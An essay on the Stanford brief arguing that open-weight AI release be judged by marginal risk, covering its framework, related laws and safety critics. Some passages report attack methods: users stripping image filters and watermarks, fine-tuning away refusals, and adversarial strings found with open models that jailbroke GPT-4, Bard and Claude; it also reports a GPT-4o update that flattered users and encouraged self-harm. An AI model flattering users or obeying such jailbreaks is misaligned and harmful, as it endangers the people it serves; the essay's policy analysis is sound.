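# "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models": the Stanford case for evidence of marginal risk, and its critics

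## What the Stanford authors argued and how they define marginal risk

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and people adapt to many tasks. In 2023 the usual examples were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2. OpenAI kept GPT-4 on servers it controlled and let customers send requests to it. Meta published Llama 2's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A model counts as open if its weights are widely available, even if its training data and code stay private. All other models count as closed, including those that anyone can use through a website.

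By late 2023 governments were deciding what to do about open models. The White House had ordered a report on them, and negotiators in Brussels were arguing over exemptions from the EU's AI Act. Ten researchers, most of them at Stanford and Princeton, proposed a test. Before limiting the release of weights, policymakers should find out how much risk open models add to what closed models and older technologies already make possible. The authors call this addition the marginal risk. (They also argued that many AI rules written for everyone weigh more heavily on open developers.)

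### From a workshop to *Science*

The argument goes back to a workshop that research centers at Princeton and Stanford held in September 2023, with speakers from Meta, Mozilla, Google DeepMind, Hugging Face and the US government. Klyman reports in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* that the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho asked there whether regulation was necessary "given the marginal risk of foundation models relative to the counterfactual". Ho then asked more specifically whether open models need their own regulation.

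*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is a short issue brief based on the lessons of the workshop. Stanford HAI, the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, published it on 13 December 2023. The brief states the marginal-risk test and applies it to several kinds of misuse in about a paragraph each, but it doesn't include a method for carrying out the test.

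*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), published on 27 February 2024, set out a six-step framework for assessing marginal risk and graded earlier research against it. The group was larger this time, with 25 authors from 16 organizations according to the paper's project page (Stanford CRFM, 2024). Some of the new authors worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which all release open models, though the authors state that the views are their own, not their employers'.

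On 11 October 2024, the original ten authors published a three-page policy article in *Science* under the brief's title, *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). Its abstract replaces Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and shifts the emphasis. The brief's summary had called marginal risk "the critical question", whereas the *Science* abstract has one sentence on the possibility of distinct risks and then ends with policy proposals that may hurt open developers more than closed ones. The content of the article seems to have changed less. AcaWiki's wiki summary of it lists the marginal-risk test, the gradient of release, and policy examples on liability, watermarking and training data, all of which were in the brief. It also lists sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent, which were the brief's main exception to the finding of thin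 evidence.

### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

Bommasani and colleagues describe a gradient of release, divided into closed and open halves. They adapted it from earlier work by the researcher Irene Solaiman and gave an example of each level as of 2023.

| What outsiders can get | Example in the 2023 brief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Flamingo (Google DeepMind) |
| Use through a website | Pi (Inflection) |
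| Use through an API, so that other software can call the model | GPT-4 (OpenAI) |
| Fine-tuning through an API | GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) |
| The weights | Llama 2 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
| Weights, data and code, without such limits | GPT-NeoX (EleutherAI) |

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The paper draws the line between closed and open just above Llama 2, so "open" covers the last three rows. Most prominent releases now fall in the first of those three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition calls for. The report does mention a full release, in which a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code for a national model.

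The line is drawn at weights because releasing them is what makes the developer lose control of the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch how customers use it, ban an account, tighten a filter or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are on other people's machines, the developer can do little more than ask hosting sites to stop further downloads. Existing copies keep working, and people can pass them on. Kapoor and colleagues write that "open release of model weights is irreversible."

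The Stanford authors describe two cases in which a developer's restrictions had little effect after release. Stability AI published the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with filters against sexual content, and users easily got around them. In March 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a noncommercial license. The weights soon leaked, and two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to complain about how the company had released them.

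The authors acknowledge that closed models also carry risks. Attackers can use prompts to get around a closed model's refusals, and where a company sells fine-tuning through an API, a customer may be able to train the refusals away. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues also warn against basing regulation on weights alone, since a hostile actor with open data and source code could train a comparable model without the original weights. The 2024 paper puts the computing cost of training the Llama 2 series at around $6 million, which a state could afford but a lone hobbyist could not.

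### The benefits, with the authors' caveats

The brief claims that open models distribute power, speed up innovation and improve transparency. The 2024 paper splits these three benefits into five and qualifies nearly all of them.

The authors argue that open models spread the power to decide what a model may do. The developer of a closed model sets the rules for every user, and if thousands of products depend on that model, a single flaw or editorial choice affects all of them. With an open model, the people building on it can set other rules. Wider access also lowers the cost of entering the market for applications, but the authors do not expect it to increase competition in the upstream markets for chips and computing, where a few firms dominate.

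Open models help innovation in practical ways because a hospital or a bank can run and adapt one on its own hardware without sending confidential records to anyone. Researchers also benefit, since work on how models function internally often requires the weights, and a study that used a closed model is hard to repeat after the company retires it. However, open developers generally do not see how people use their models, so they lack the feedback that closed developers use to improve theirs. Some research also requires more than the weights, since a researcher cannot find out whether a bias came from the training data without seeing that data.

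Transparency was the one benefit the brief quantified. It cited the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which several of the brief's authors had also built and which scores how much developers disclose about their models and practices. Open developers scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed ones. In the latest edition, from December 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still puts the five open-weight developers ahead of the eight closed ones, overall and in every domain. But Alibaba scored 26 out of 100 and DeepSeek 32, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* records a fall for Meta from 60 to 31 in a single year. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives the average for all thirteen companies as 40, so the other two open developers must average more than 55 for the open group to be ahead. The group's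 lead therefore depends on those two companies, while the best-known open developers are in the bottom half of the table.

Scores generally fell between 2024 and 2025, partly because several indicators were made harder to satisfy, so comparisons across years are rough. But the 2025 scores alone show that publishing weights does not by itself make a company transparent about anything else. Kapoor and colleagues had already written in 2024 that weights allow some kinds of outside scrutiny but do not guarantee it, and that weights reveal nothing about labor practices, energy use or what happens after release.

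In December 2023, "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" called the benefits of open models "clear". Two months later, in the longer paper, a larger group described the economic benefits as theoretical and their size as "largely undocumented", and urged competition regulators to measure them. The authors' complaint that research on risks asserts more than it has measured also applied to much of the case for benefits, as they more or less acknowledge in the longer paper.

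### Marginal risk and its two baselines

Marginal risk is the risk to society from a specific misuse when an open model is available, minus the risk from the same misuse when the model is not available. A limit on open release could remove at most this difference.

"Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" uses two baselines for marginal risk. One is the help an attacker could get from a closed model, such as a commercial chatbot, and the other is the help available from older technology, such as a search engine or Photoshop. An analyst has to say which baseline is in use, because the same model can add a lot of risk relative to one and little relative to the other. For example, people who make sexual images of a real person had Photoshop long before they had image generators, but an open image model fine-tuned for the purpose requires far less skill. The comparison with a closed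 image generator is different, because its developer can refuse the request.

The closed-model baseline depends on how well closed developers guard their models. If their safeguards are poor, an attacker gains little by switching to an open model, so the open model's marginal risk is low, even though the total danger is higher than it would be if the closed models were well guarded. A low marginal risk is therefore an argument against singling out open models, but it is not evidence that the misuse in question is rare or harmless.

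In the blog post *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which shares the longer paper's title, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues give a cautionary example of a study without a baseline. In October 2023, MIT researchers reported that an open language model could help a user find information on pandemic pathogens, and they advised against letting the weights of such models spread. They had not checked how much of this information a person could find online without the model.

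### The six steps, applied to a phishing email

The framework borrows from threat modeling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system, how, and what defenses are in place. As an example, Kapoor and colleagues applied all six steps of the framework to a 2023 study by the researcher Julian Hazell, which examined how language models could help criminals produce spear-phishing emails at scale. These are fraudulent messages, each written for one particular recipient.

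The analyst first defines the threat by naming the misuse, describing how someone would carry it out, and specifying who the attacker is and what resources they have, since a lone scammer and an intelligence service call for different analyses. Hazell did this clearly, describing the attackers as people with little skill who plan the campaign and use the model for the writing.

The next step is to establish the existing risk, which is how much harm this kind of attack does without open models. Criminals sent convincing phishing emails before language models could write them. Hazell gave examples of successful scams but did not estimate how much spear-phishing harms society overall, so there is no baseline for measuring an increase.

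The third step covers existing defenses. Email providers scan messages and the network traffic of senders. Operating systems and browsers warn people about malware they have downloaded. These defenses work much the same way whether a person or a machine wrote the text. Hazell mentioned some defenses briefly but said little about how well they perform, and Kapoor and colleagues marked the step as absent.

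The analyst then assesses the marginal risk itself, meaning what an open model changes given the attacks that already happen and the defenses already in place. In the brief, Bommasani and colleagues had suggested that open models change little for spear-phishing. They argued that closed models can write such emails too, and that the danger comes from the malware that accompanies an email, which better prose does not hide. That reasoning is weaker for messages that carry no malware and simply ask for a password or a bank transfer. This step, too, was missing from Hazell's study, which did not analyze how open models would get an attacker past the defenses in email services and operating systems.

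The fifth step is to assess how easily defenders could respond to any remaining new risk. They can improve existing defenses or build new ones, and foundation models may help with the latter. Hazell discussed AI-based defenses and possible rules for developers, but did not establish how robust current protections are or whether more are needed.

Finally, the analyst lists uncertainties and assumptions. An alarming conclusion about phishing may depend on the assumption that existing filters will fail, or that writing emails was a serious burden for criminals before AI. Hazell did not state such assumptions.

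Four of the six steps concern threats and defenses that exist, or could exist, apart from the open model. The authors intended this. An analyst who follows an attack from start to finish will notice points unrelated to the release of weights where it could be stopped, such as the spam filter or the browser warning, and the authors often think it is better to stop the attack there.

### Six incomplete studies out of seven

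Kapoor and colleagues chose one study for each of seven misuse vectors, which are specific ways of doing harm with a model. Besides Hazell's, these were Seger and colleagues (2023) on malware, Musser (2023) on disinformation, Gopal and colleagues (2023) on pandemic pathogens (the MIT study), Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) on voice-cloning scams, Lakatos (2023) on nonconsensual intimate imagery, and Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) on child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues marked each step as complete, partial or absent in each study. The marks for the fourth step, evidence of marginal risk, matter most.

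| Study | Evidence of marginal risk | What the graders found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazell, spear-phishing | Absent | How open models would defeat existing email and system defenses |
| Seger and colleagues, malware | Absent | Any incident involving an open model; comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Musser, disinformation | Absent | The cost of spreading content, as opposed to writing it; evidence that it works |
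| Gopal and colleagues, pathogens | Absent | Comparison with information already online |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone, voice cloning | Partial | More than minimal comparison with closed models or other technologies |
| Lakatos, intimate imagery | Partial | Comparison with closed models or with tools such as Photoshop |
| Thiel and colleagues, child abuse material | Complete | Nothing |

Only the last study fully addressed all six steps, and it found harm. Thiel and colleagues measured the existing level of the problem (photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they studied), showed that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion, and reviewed the available defenses and the weaknesses of each. So evidence of danger can meet the framework's standard.

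The authors warn that an incomplete mark for the other six does not mean a study is flawed, only that it is insufficient evidence on its own that open models increase the risk to society. The warning is fair, and it also limits what readers can conclude from the tally. Studies did not have to compare open models with anything to be included, so several lost marks on a question their authors had not set out to answer. The graders also chose just one study per vector, so "six of seven" describes a sample of what researchers had written by early 2024 and does not estimate how dangerous open models are.

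The authors applied the framework to two kinds of misuse and found that marginal risk was low at the time for the automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for nonconsensual intimate imagery.

### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues say that their six steps cannot settle whether to release a model. The steps produce an assessment of added risk, but they provide no way to weigh it against added benefits and don't account for what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model closed.

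The framework also works only for risks that somebody has thought of, because its first step requires a named threat. The authors concede that they have no method for "unknown unknowns". This matters more for open models than for closed ones, because a developer who discovers a new kind of misuse after releasing the weights cannot take them back. The framework also does not bring about the cooperation it may call for, such as between the developer of an image model and the social media platforms where abusive images circulate.

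In a footnote, the authors also exclude scenarios in which foundation models, including open ones, contribute to an AI system taking control from humans. Some researchers worry about these scenarios, but the authors call them speculative. Their definition of marginal risk covers only intentional misuse by people, so it leaves out accidents and the behavior of AI systems themselves.

*Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* says that weak evidence of marginal risk does not mean there is no risk. In the blog post, Kapoor and colleagues add that low marginal risk today does not prove that it will stay low as models and defenses change. *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, a post from the week of the brief, supports investment in early-warning indicators for risks that have not yet appeared. Until the indicators show such risks, the authors want policymakers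 to be slow to adopt rules that would reduce the benefits of open models without reducing the harm. Neither that post nor the brief specifies what indicator reading would be enough to change this advice.

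## Why the authors say many AI rules burden open developers more

Bommasani and colleagues' second argument is that a law can be worded the same for every developer and still burden open developers more. Open developers have far less control over what people do with a model after release. They also tend to have less money, since the largest AI companies mostly keep their models closed. This argument does not depend on measuring marginal risk.

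The point about money is the weaker of the two. Meta was a wealthy open developer in 2023, and a legislature can exempt small firms by setting a revenue threshold. The lack of control is harder to fix by law, because Meta, like a university lab, can't monitor a copy of Llama on a stranger's computer.

### Liability for what users do

In September 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a short framework for an AI law. It would have let a regulator and private plaintiffs hold AI companies liable when their models caused harms such as privacy breaches. Bommasani and colleagues use it as their example of liability for downstream harm, which is harm that someone else later does with the model.

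Suppose a developer publishes a model that refuses to help with fraud. A stranger fine-tunes the refusals away and passes the altered model to a scammer, who defrauds someone. The victim can't find either of them and sues the original developer, who had no way to detect or stop the fraud. A closed developer facing the same liability can police its customers and charge them enough to cover the remaining risk. Some closed developers promised in 2023 to protect their customers against copyright claims. An open developer's only sure protection is not to release the weights, so the authors expect such liability to discourage open release.

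The strength of the effect would depend on the standard of fault, which the brief does not discuss. The argument holds if developers must pay for any harm their models contribute to. Under a negligence standard, a court would ask whether releasing the model was reasonable given what the developer knew, and a developer that had tested the model carefully would have a defense.

Lawmakers could also move the duty to whoever changed the model. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball would treat anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. That works when the person is an identifiable company, but it doesn't help the victim of a scammer who can't be identified.

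### Watermarks that users can remove

Many governments wanted developers to mark AI output so that people could recognize it. The brief lists the US executive order of October 2023, China's rules on generative AI and the G7's voluntary code, among others. Open developers may be technically unable to meet this requirement.

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word) and then picking one. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key to mark some words as favored at each step, and the software that picks the words chooses favored ones slightly more often. A detector with the key can later check whether a text contains more of them than expected by chance. But this software is separate from the model's weights, so people who download the weights can use their own software instead. The first Stable Diffusion release had the same weakness,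 because users could delete the step in the published code that added the watermark. A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, but further fine-tuning may erase it.

Bommasani and colleagues think tracking the origin of trustworthy content is more promising, because it needs only the cooperation of honest people. A news organization could sign its photographs, for example. A signature can show that a photograph is authentic, but its absence doesn't reveal a fake, since an authentic photograph may also be unsigned. Open developers could feasibly comply with a rule that only required them to ship models with watermarking switched on, and this would mark the output of users who don't bother to switch it off.

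### Why publishing training data invites lawsuits

Stability AI trained its image generator on datasets from LAION, a nonprofit that publishes links to images with their captions. Artists could search those datasets for their own work, and some sued. They could not have searched the data of a competitor that trained on the same images without disclosing it. The law therefore in effect penalizes developers that disclose their data, even when "the underlying facts are identical", as Bommasani and colleagues put it. Of the ten developers in the 2023 transparency index, the only two that had released their data openly also released their models openly.

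As a remedy, "Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models" suggests that governments should, in some cases, require every developer to disclose its training data. In the US, such a requirement could conflict with the First Amendment. According to an analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, courts usually apply their strictest test to laws that dictate what a speaker must say, but apply a milder one to commercial speech.

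The incentive to keep training data secret is real, but it concerns open data, which most developers of open-weight models do not provide. Secrecy also doesn't fully protect developers from lawsuits. Anthropic, whose models are closed, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

### Compute thresholds and image models

In 2023 OpenAI publicly called for governments to license powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The usual measure of a model's power is the number of operations used to train it. Bommasani and colleagues object that this measure misses the models used to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults, the best-documented harms of open release.

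Figures for Stable Diffusion support their claim. Stability AI reported training the first version for about 150,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion of the relevant operations per second, so the total was below 1.7 × 10²³ operations. The 2023 executive order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 600 times higher. Any threshold low enough to cover Stable Diffusion would also cover many harmless models.

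This rules out image abuse as a reason for compute-based licensing. But most supporters of licensing cite other risks, namely biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and focusing on the largest models makes more sense for those.

### When an uneven burden is fair

If publishing weights removes a safeguard, a law that makes publishing more expensive may be working as intended. Few people would call a pollution rule unfair because it costs more for a factory without filters. The brief contains evidence for this objection. It acknowledges that closed developers can deter voice-cloning scams by requiring a credit card and tracing audio to the user who made it, and that closed image generators have relatively effective safeguards against intimate imagery. In these cases, open developers find compliance hard because they lack controls that would also make misuse harder.

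As with phishing, the authors suggest looking for a choke point downstream of the model. Social media platforms decide how far disinformation spreads, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their customers, as the 2023 executive order encouraged. Such measures work whichever model the attacker used, without burdening open developers. If lawmakers do want to regulate developers, the authors ask them to consult the open-model community first.

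This answer works well for disinformation but less well for abusive images, because a platform can remove an image that somebody posts, but no platform is involved when a user generates one at home. The brief leaves open whether platforms, including CivitAI, where people share image models, are the better target for regulation. Consulting open developers would help lawmakers spot duties that those developers can't meet, though the developers also have a stake in the outcome.

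An uneven burden is not by itself an objection to a rule. What the rule requires, and when, matters more. An open developer can test a model, document it and decide not to publish it, but can't meet most duties that begin after publication.

### What governments did

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, delivered the report on open weights that the White House had ordered. The agency largely accepted the marginal-risk approach. It found too little evidence either to restrict open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It put no duties on developers, but advised the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for concern and prepare to act if models crossed them.

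The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open models from writing the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. Open developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, so the EU adopted something close to the authors' disclosure remedy. The exemption applies only to models with a free and open-source license. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licenses that restrict use by companies with many users, as Llama 2's did for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

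California's SB 1047 came closest to what the authors feared. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harms, including harms from versions that other people had fine-tuned with fewer than 3 × 10²⁵ computing operations. Removing a model's refusals takes far fewer, so the original developer would have remained responsible for those versions. Legislators did narrow the bill's shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, which is close to the Stanford authors' complaint about compute.

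Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 relies on disclosure and drops the duties concerning versions made by other people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar after amendments removed a ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

| Law | What an open developer can do | What it cannot do, or only in part |
|---|---|---|
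| EU AI Act, exempt open models | Adopt a copyright policy; summarize training data | Keep watermarks in place after users modify a system (the Act asks for marking as far as technically feasible) |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Evaluate the model; attack it in tests; report known incidents | Track incidents on other people's machines; reduce risks found after release |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Write a safety plan; test; shut down its own copies | Safeguard altered versions; trace harm back to them |
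| SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report at release; secure weights it has not yet released | Report incidents that it never hears about |
| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report known incidents within 72 hours | Report incidents that it never hears about |

Both state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which addresses most of the complaint that the rules burden developers with little money. SB 53 also contains a small marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model. The test therefore compares a model with older technology, so a developer cannot excuse a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous model that is already out.

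### Licenses, bans and export controls in 2026

Until recently, American export policy favored open models. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule put controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but not open ones, as the law firm King & Spalding explains in *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. In August 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that America should offer "the best open models" for export, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

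In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The administration's voluntary safety review apparently skipped open models altogether, which MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, considers a mistake. For a few months, then, closed developers carried the heavier burden, the reverse of the imbalance that *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* describes. Both imbalances arose because a government can enforce its orders about a hosted model.

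In July, a Chinese open model matched leading American systems, and officials talked of keeping Chinese models out of the US. Seventy-seven companies and organizations signed a letter against broad or premature restrictions on open weights, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*. In the letter, which Microsoft (2026) published, they argue that open models help defenders find and fix flaws, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Many signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but their argument could still be right.

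By December Congress had several bills before it, and their effects on open developers differ:

- **Licensing.** Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report. An open developer could apply for approval like anyone else. But a regulator that can never reverse its decision has good reason to ask for more proof.
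- **Emergency orders.** Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The July version, which Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) describes, limits provisional orders to 45 days and final ones to 90, unless renewed. This suits a hosted model. For published weights, an order could stop further distribution by the developer but could not reach existing copies. 
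- **Shutdown.** The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their most advanced models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). No developer can do that for copies it has given away, so a strict reading would amount to a ban on publishing such models.

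The FRONTIER summary doesn't mention open weights, though the bill would treat them very differently in practice. It does include a marginal-risk element, because its definition of catastrophic risk counts help with weapons only if that help is "not otherwise publicly available".

Any American law that forbids publication faces a constitutional question. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program. He sued, and a district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Commentators disagree about whether this protects model weights. An essay in Lawfare points out that the court dealt with code that humans write and read, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read. Another Lawfare essay replies that language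 models are built from human expression and deserve the fullest protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled but advises lawmakers to build speech protections into any licensing system anyway. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path left for federal regulation of open models.

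The practical objection may be more serious. Open models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them once they are public, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. A ban could bind American developers, hosting sites and businesses, but Chinese labs would keep publishing open models. Lawfare reported in 2026 that the UK's AI Security Institute put the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, an American ban alone would delay the spread of a dangerous capability by months at most. Defenders could still use those months to patch their systems, and a ban that China joined would delay the spread longer.

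## Objections from AI safety researchers and the replies

Safety researchers have raised most of their objections in work on open release in general or on how AI companies should judge their own models, not in direct replies to the Stanford texts. Nearly all of them think comparing a model with the alternatives is useful, but they dispute which baseline people choose, what people do while evidence is missing, and which risks the comparison covers. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, rejects marginal risk as a measure.

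### Release cannot be undone

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues set out the safety case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), shortly before the Stanford brief appeared. It is the malware study that Kapoor and colleagues later graded, and Julian Hazell and Aviv Ovadya, two of its co-authors, also wrote other studies in that table. Seger and colleagues agree that open-sourcing has brought large net benefits for most software and AI so far, and that the models of 2023 arguably fell short of the most extreme dangers. They worry about the models that come next, because developers often discover what a model can do only after deployment, and publishing a model cannot be undone. They therefore consider it prudent to assume that the next generation could be dangerous, and expect some models to be too risky to open, "at least initially".

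*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026), whose authors include both Seger and Bommasani, uses an example from OpenAI to show why the ability to reverse a release matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which later had over 3 million downloads a month.

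The two camps disagree about what to do before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Suppose a year of testing would settle the question. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous, *H* the net harm it would do if released, and *B* the benefit of having it openly available during that year. Waiting is better if *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, because a developer who waits can still publish a safe model later. Both camps could accept this. But when nobody has measured *p* or *H*, the outcome depends on whether the default is to release or to wait. Bommasani and colleagues want evidence before a government restricts a release, while Seger and colleagues want a rigorous risk assessment before a developer releases a model.

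The best reply is that irreversibility matters less when a similar model is already public, because *H* then includes only what the new model adds. But this reply doesn't apply to the first open model with a dangerous new ability, which is the case Seger and colleagues worry about. Restrictions also have drawbacks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures and governments that wait may leave society exposed.

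At least one open developer has accepted part of the objection. Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) for the Chinese safety organization Concordia AI and for Z.AI, which publishes open models. The framework uses marginal risk, but it shifts some of the burden of proof by proposing that test results trigger precautions earlier for open weights than for closed ones, since the developer can't add controls after release.

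### Small steps from a moving baseline

If each of ten open releases raised the existing risk by 3%, each increase would look small, but the total risk would rise by about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured such a series.

Safety researchers often call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies it to open weights, arguing that a developer should not justify a release by comparing it with the developer's own previous open release, which would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites Kapoor and colleagues and favors marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks, but warns that each company may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to.

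By 2025, companies had begun to write comparisons with competitors' risks into their safety policies. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found them in at least six of thirteen published frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without comparable ones, though OpenAI promised to stay more protective than that competitor. Williams and colleagues call marginal risk "a sensible approach" in general, but they doubt that total risk would stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards in response to a competitor. Attackers may not know which model has the weakest safeguards. They may also find it hard to switch from a hosted model to an open one, or do more damage with two models than with either alone.

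These policies matter for the Stanford test because open releases can change its closed-model baseline. A dangerous open model gives closed developers a reason to relax their safeguards, and once they do, the next open model adds less risk by comparison. Seger and colleagues describe another way open weights can weaken closed models' safeguards. In 2023 researchers used two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made chatbots obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude. An analyst who measured only the gap between open and closed models would miss both effects.

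The fix is fairly simple in principle. Regulators could keep the baseline fixed and limit the total risk. If they allowed risk to rise at most 20% above its level before the first release, the seventh release in the illustration would exceed the limit. The Stanford paper's other baseline, older technology, is already nearly fixed, since a search engine does not become much more dangerous each time a lab publishes a model. The paper's framework also includes assessing the existing level of harm, so an analyst who repeated that step for every release would see the total rise. But the framework does not set a level at which releases should stop.

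### Krueger's case against the measure

Krueger thinks a better baseline would not be enough. In a post titled *marginal risk is bs*, he imagines a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and argues that the existence of another equally careless laboratory would not make this acceptable. He adds that developers can keep their marginal risk low by taking smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1% in a month would together add about 10%. He criticizes developers of the most advanced AI, open or closed, and does not mention the Stanford texts.

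A reader of the post answered with some arithmetic. Suppose that three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI, and that whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of having failed to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9, or about 89%. With two developers it is (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9, or about 86%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Krueger had suggested that one developer's share would be between a third and a tenth of the total, and he conceded that this was naive. But I would not count the example as a defeat for him, 

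since each of the three developers could truthfully report a small marginal risk while the total was intolerable.

Williams and colleagues find the same pattern in asbestos cases. If a worker had jobs at five mines, and exposure at any two would have caused the disease, each company could argue that its precautions would have changed nothing. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold them all liable.

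A defender of the Stanford test can answer that blame and policy are separate matters. A government deciding whether to forbid a release needs to know what the ban would prevent, which is the marginal risk. This is right for a government that controls only one release among many, but one that could restrict all of them, alone or by treaty, should compare a world with all of these models to a world with none, so Krueger's complaint that marginal thinking discourages coordination still stands.

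### What the International AI Safety Report agreed on

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a regular scientific assessment of advanced AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), reported that "high-level consensus has emerged" on judging openness by marginal risk. The writing group included Seger as well as Bommasani and Kapoor, so the agreement extended beyond the measure's advocates.

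The consensus was conditional on companies or regulators first setting a stable level of tolerable risk, because small increases in risk could otherwise add up to the release of an unacceptably dangerous technology. Bengio also noted that most research did not evaluate the marginal risk of open models at all. But better defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models improved.

Bengio and colleagues are less supportive of the marginal risk approach in the 2026 edition. They call it "one approach", add that it is "complex in practice", and repeat the warning about small increases. Bommasani, Kapoor and Seger were all in the writing group again. The baseline also changed, from "closed models or existing technology" in the 2025 edition to existing models in general. The newer wording allows earlier open releases to count as part of the baseline, which is the starting point of the boiling-frog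 problem.

### Tests of today's models

In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini represented Google in arguing that this caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini now says in *machines of ruthless efficiency* that he was "right for the wrong reasons". In his view, the model was harmless because its abilities were so limited, and the people who worried about its successors had the better argument.

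Evidence that open models add little risk could also become outdated, even if it was accurate when collected. Seger and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2023 work with biosecurity experts, which found effects that were "likely small today" but might become substantial within two to three years.

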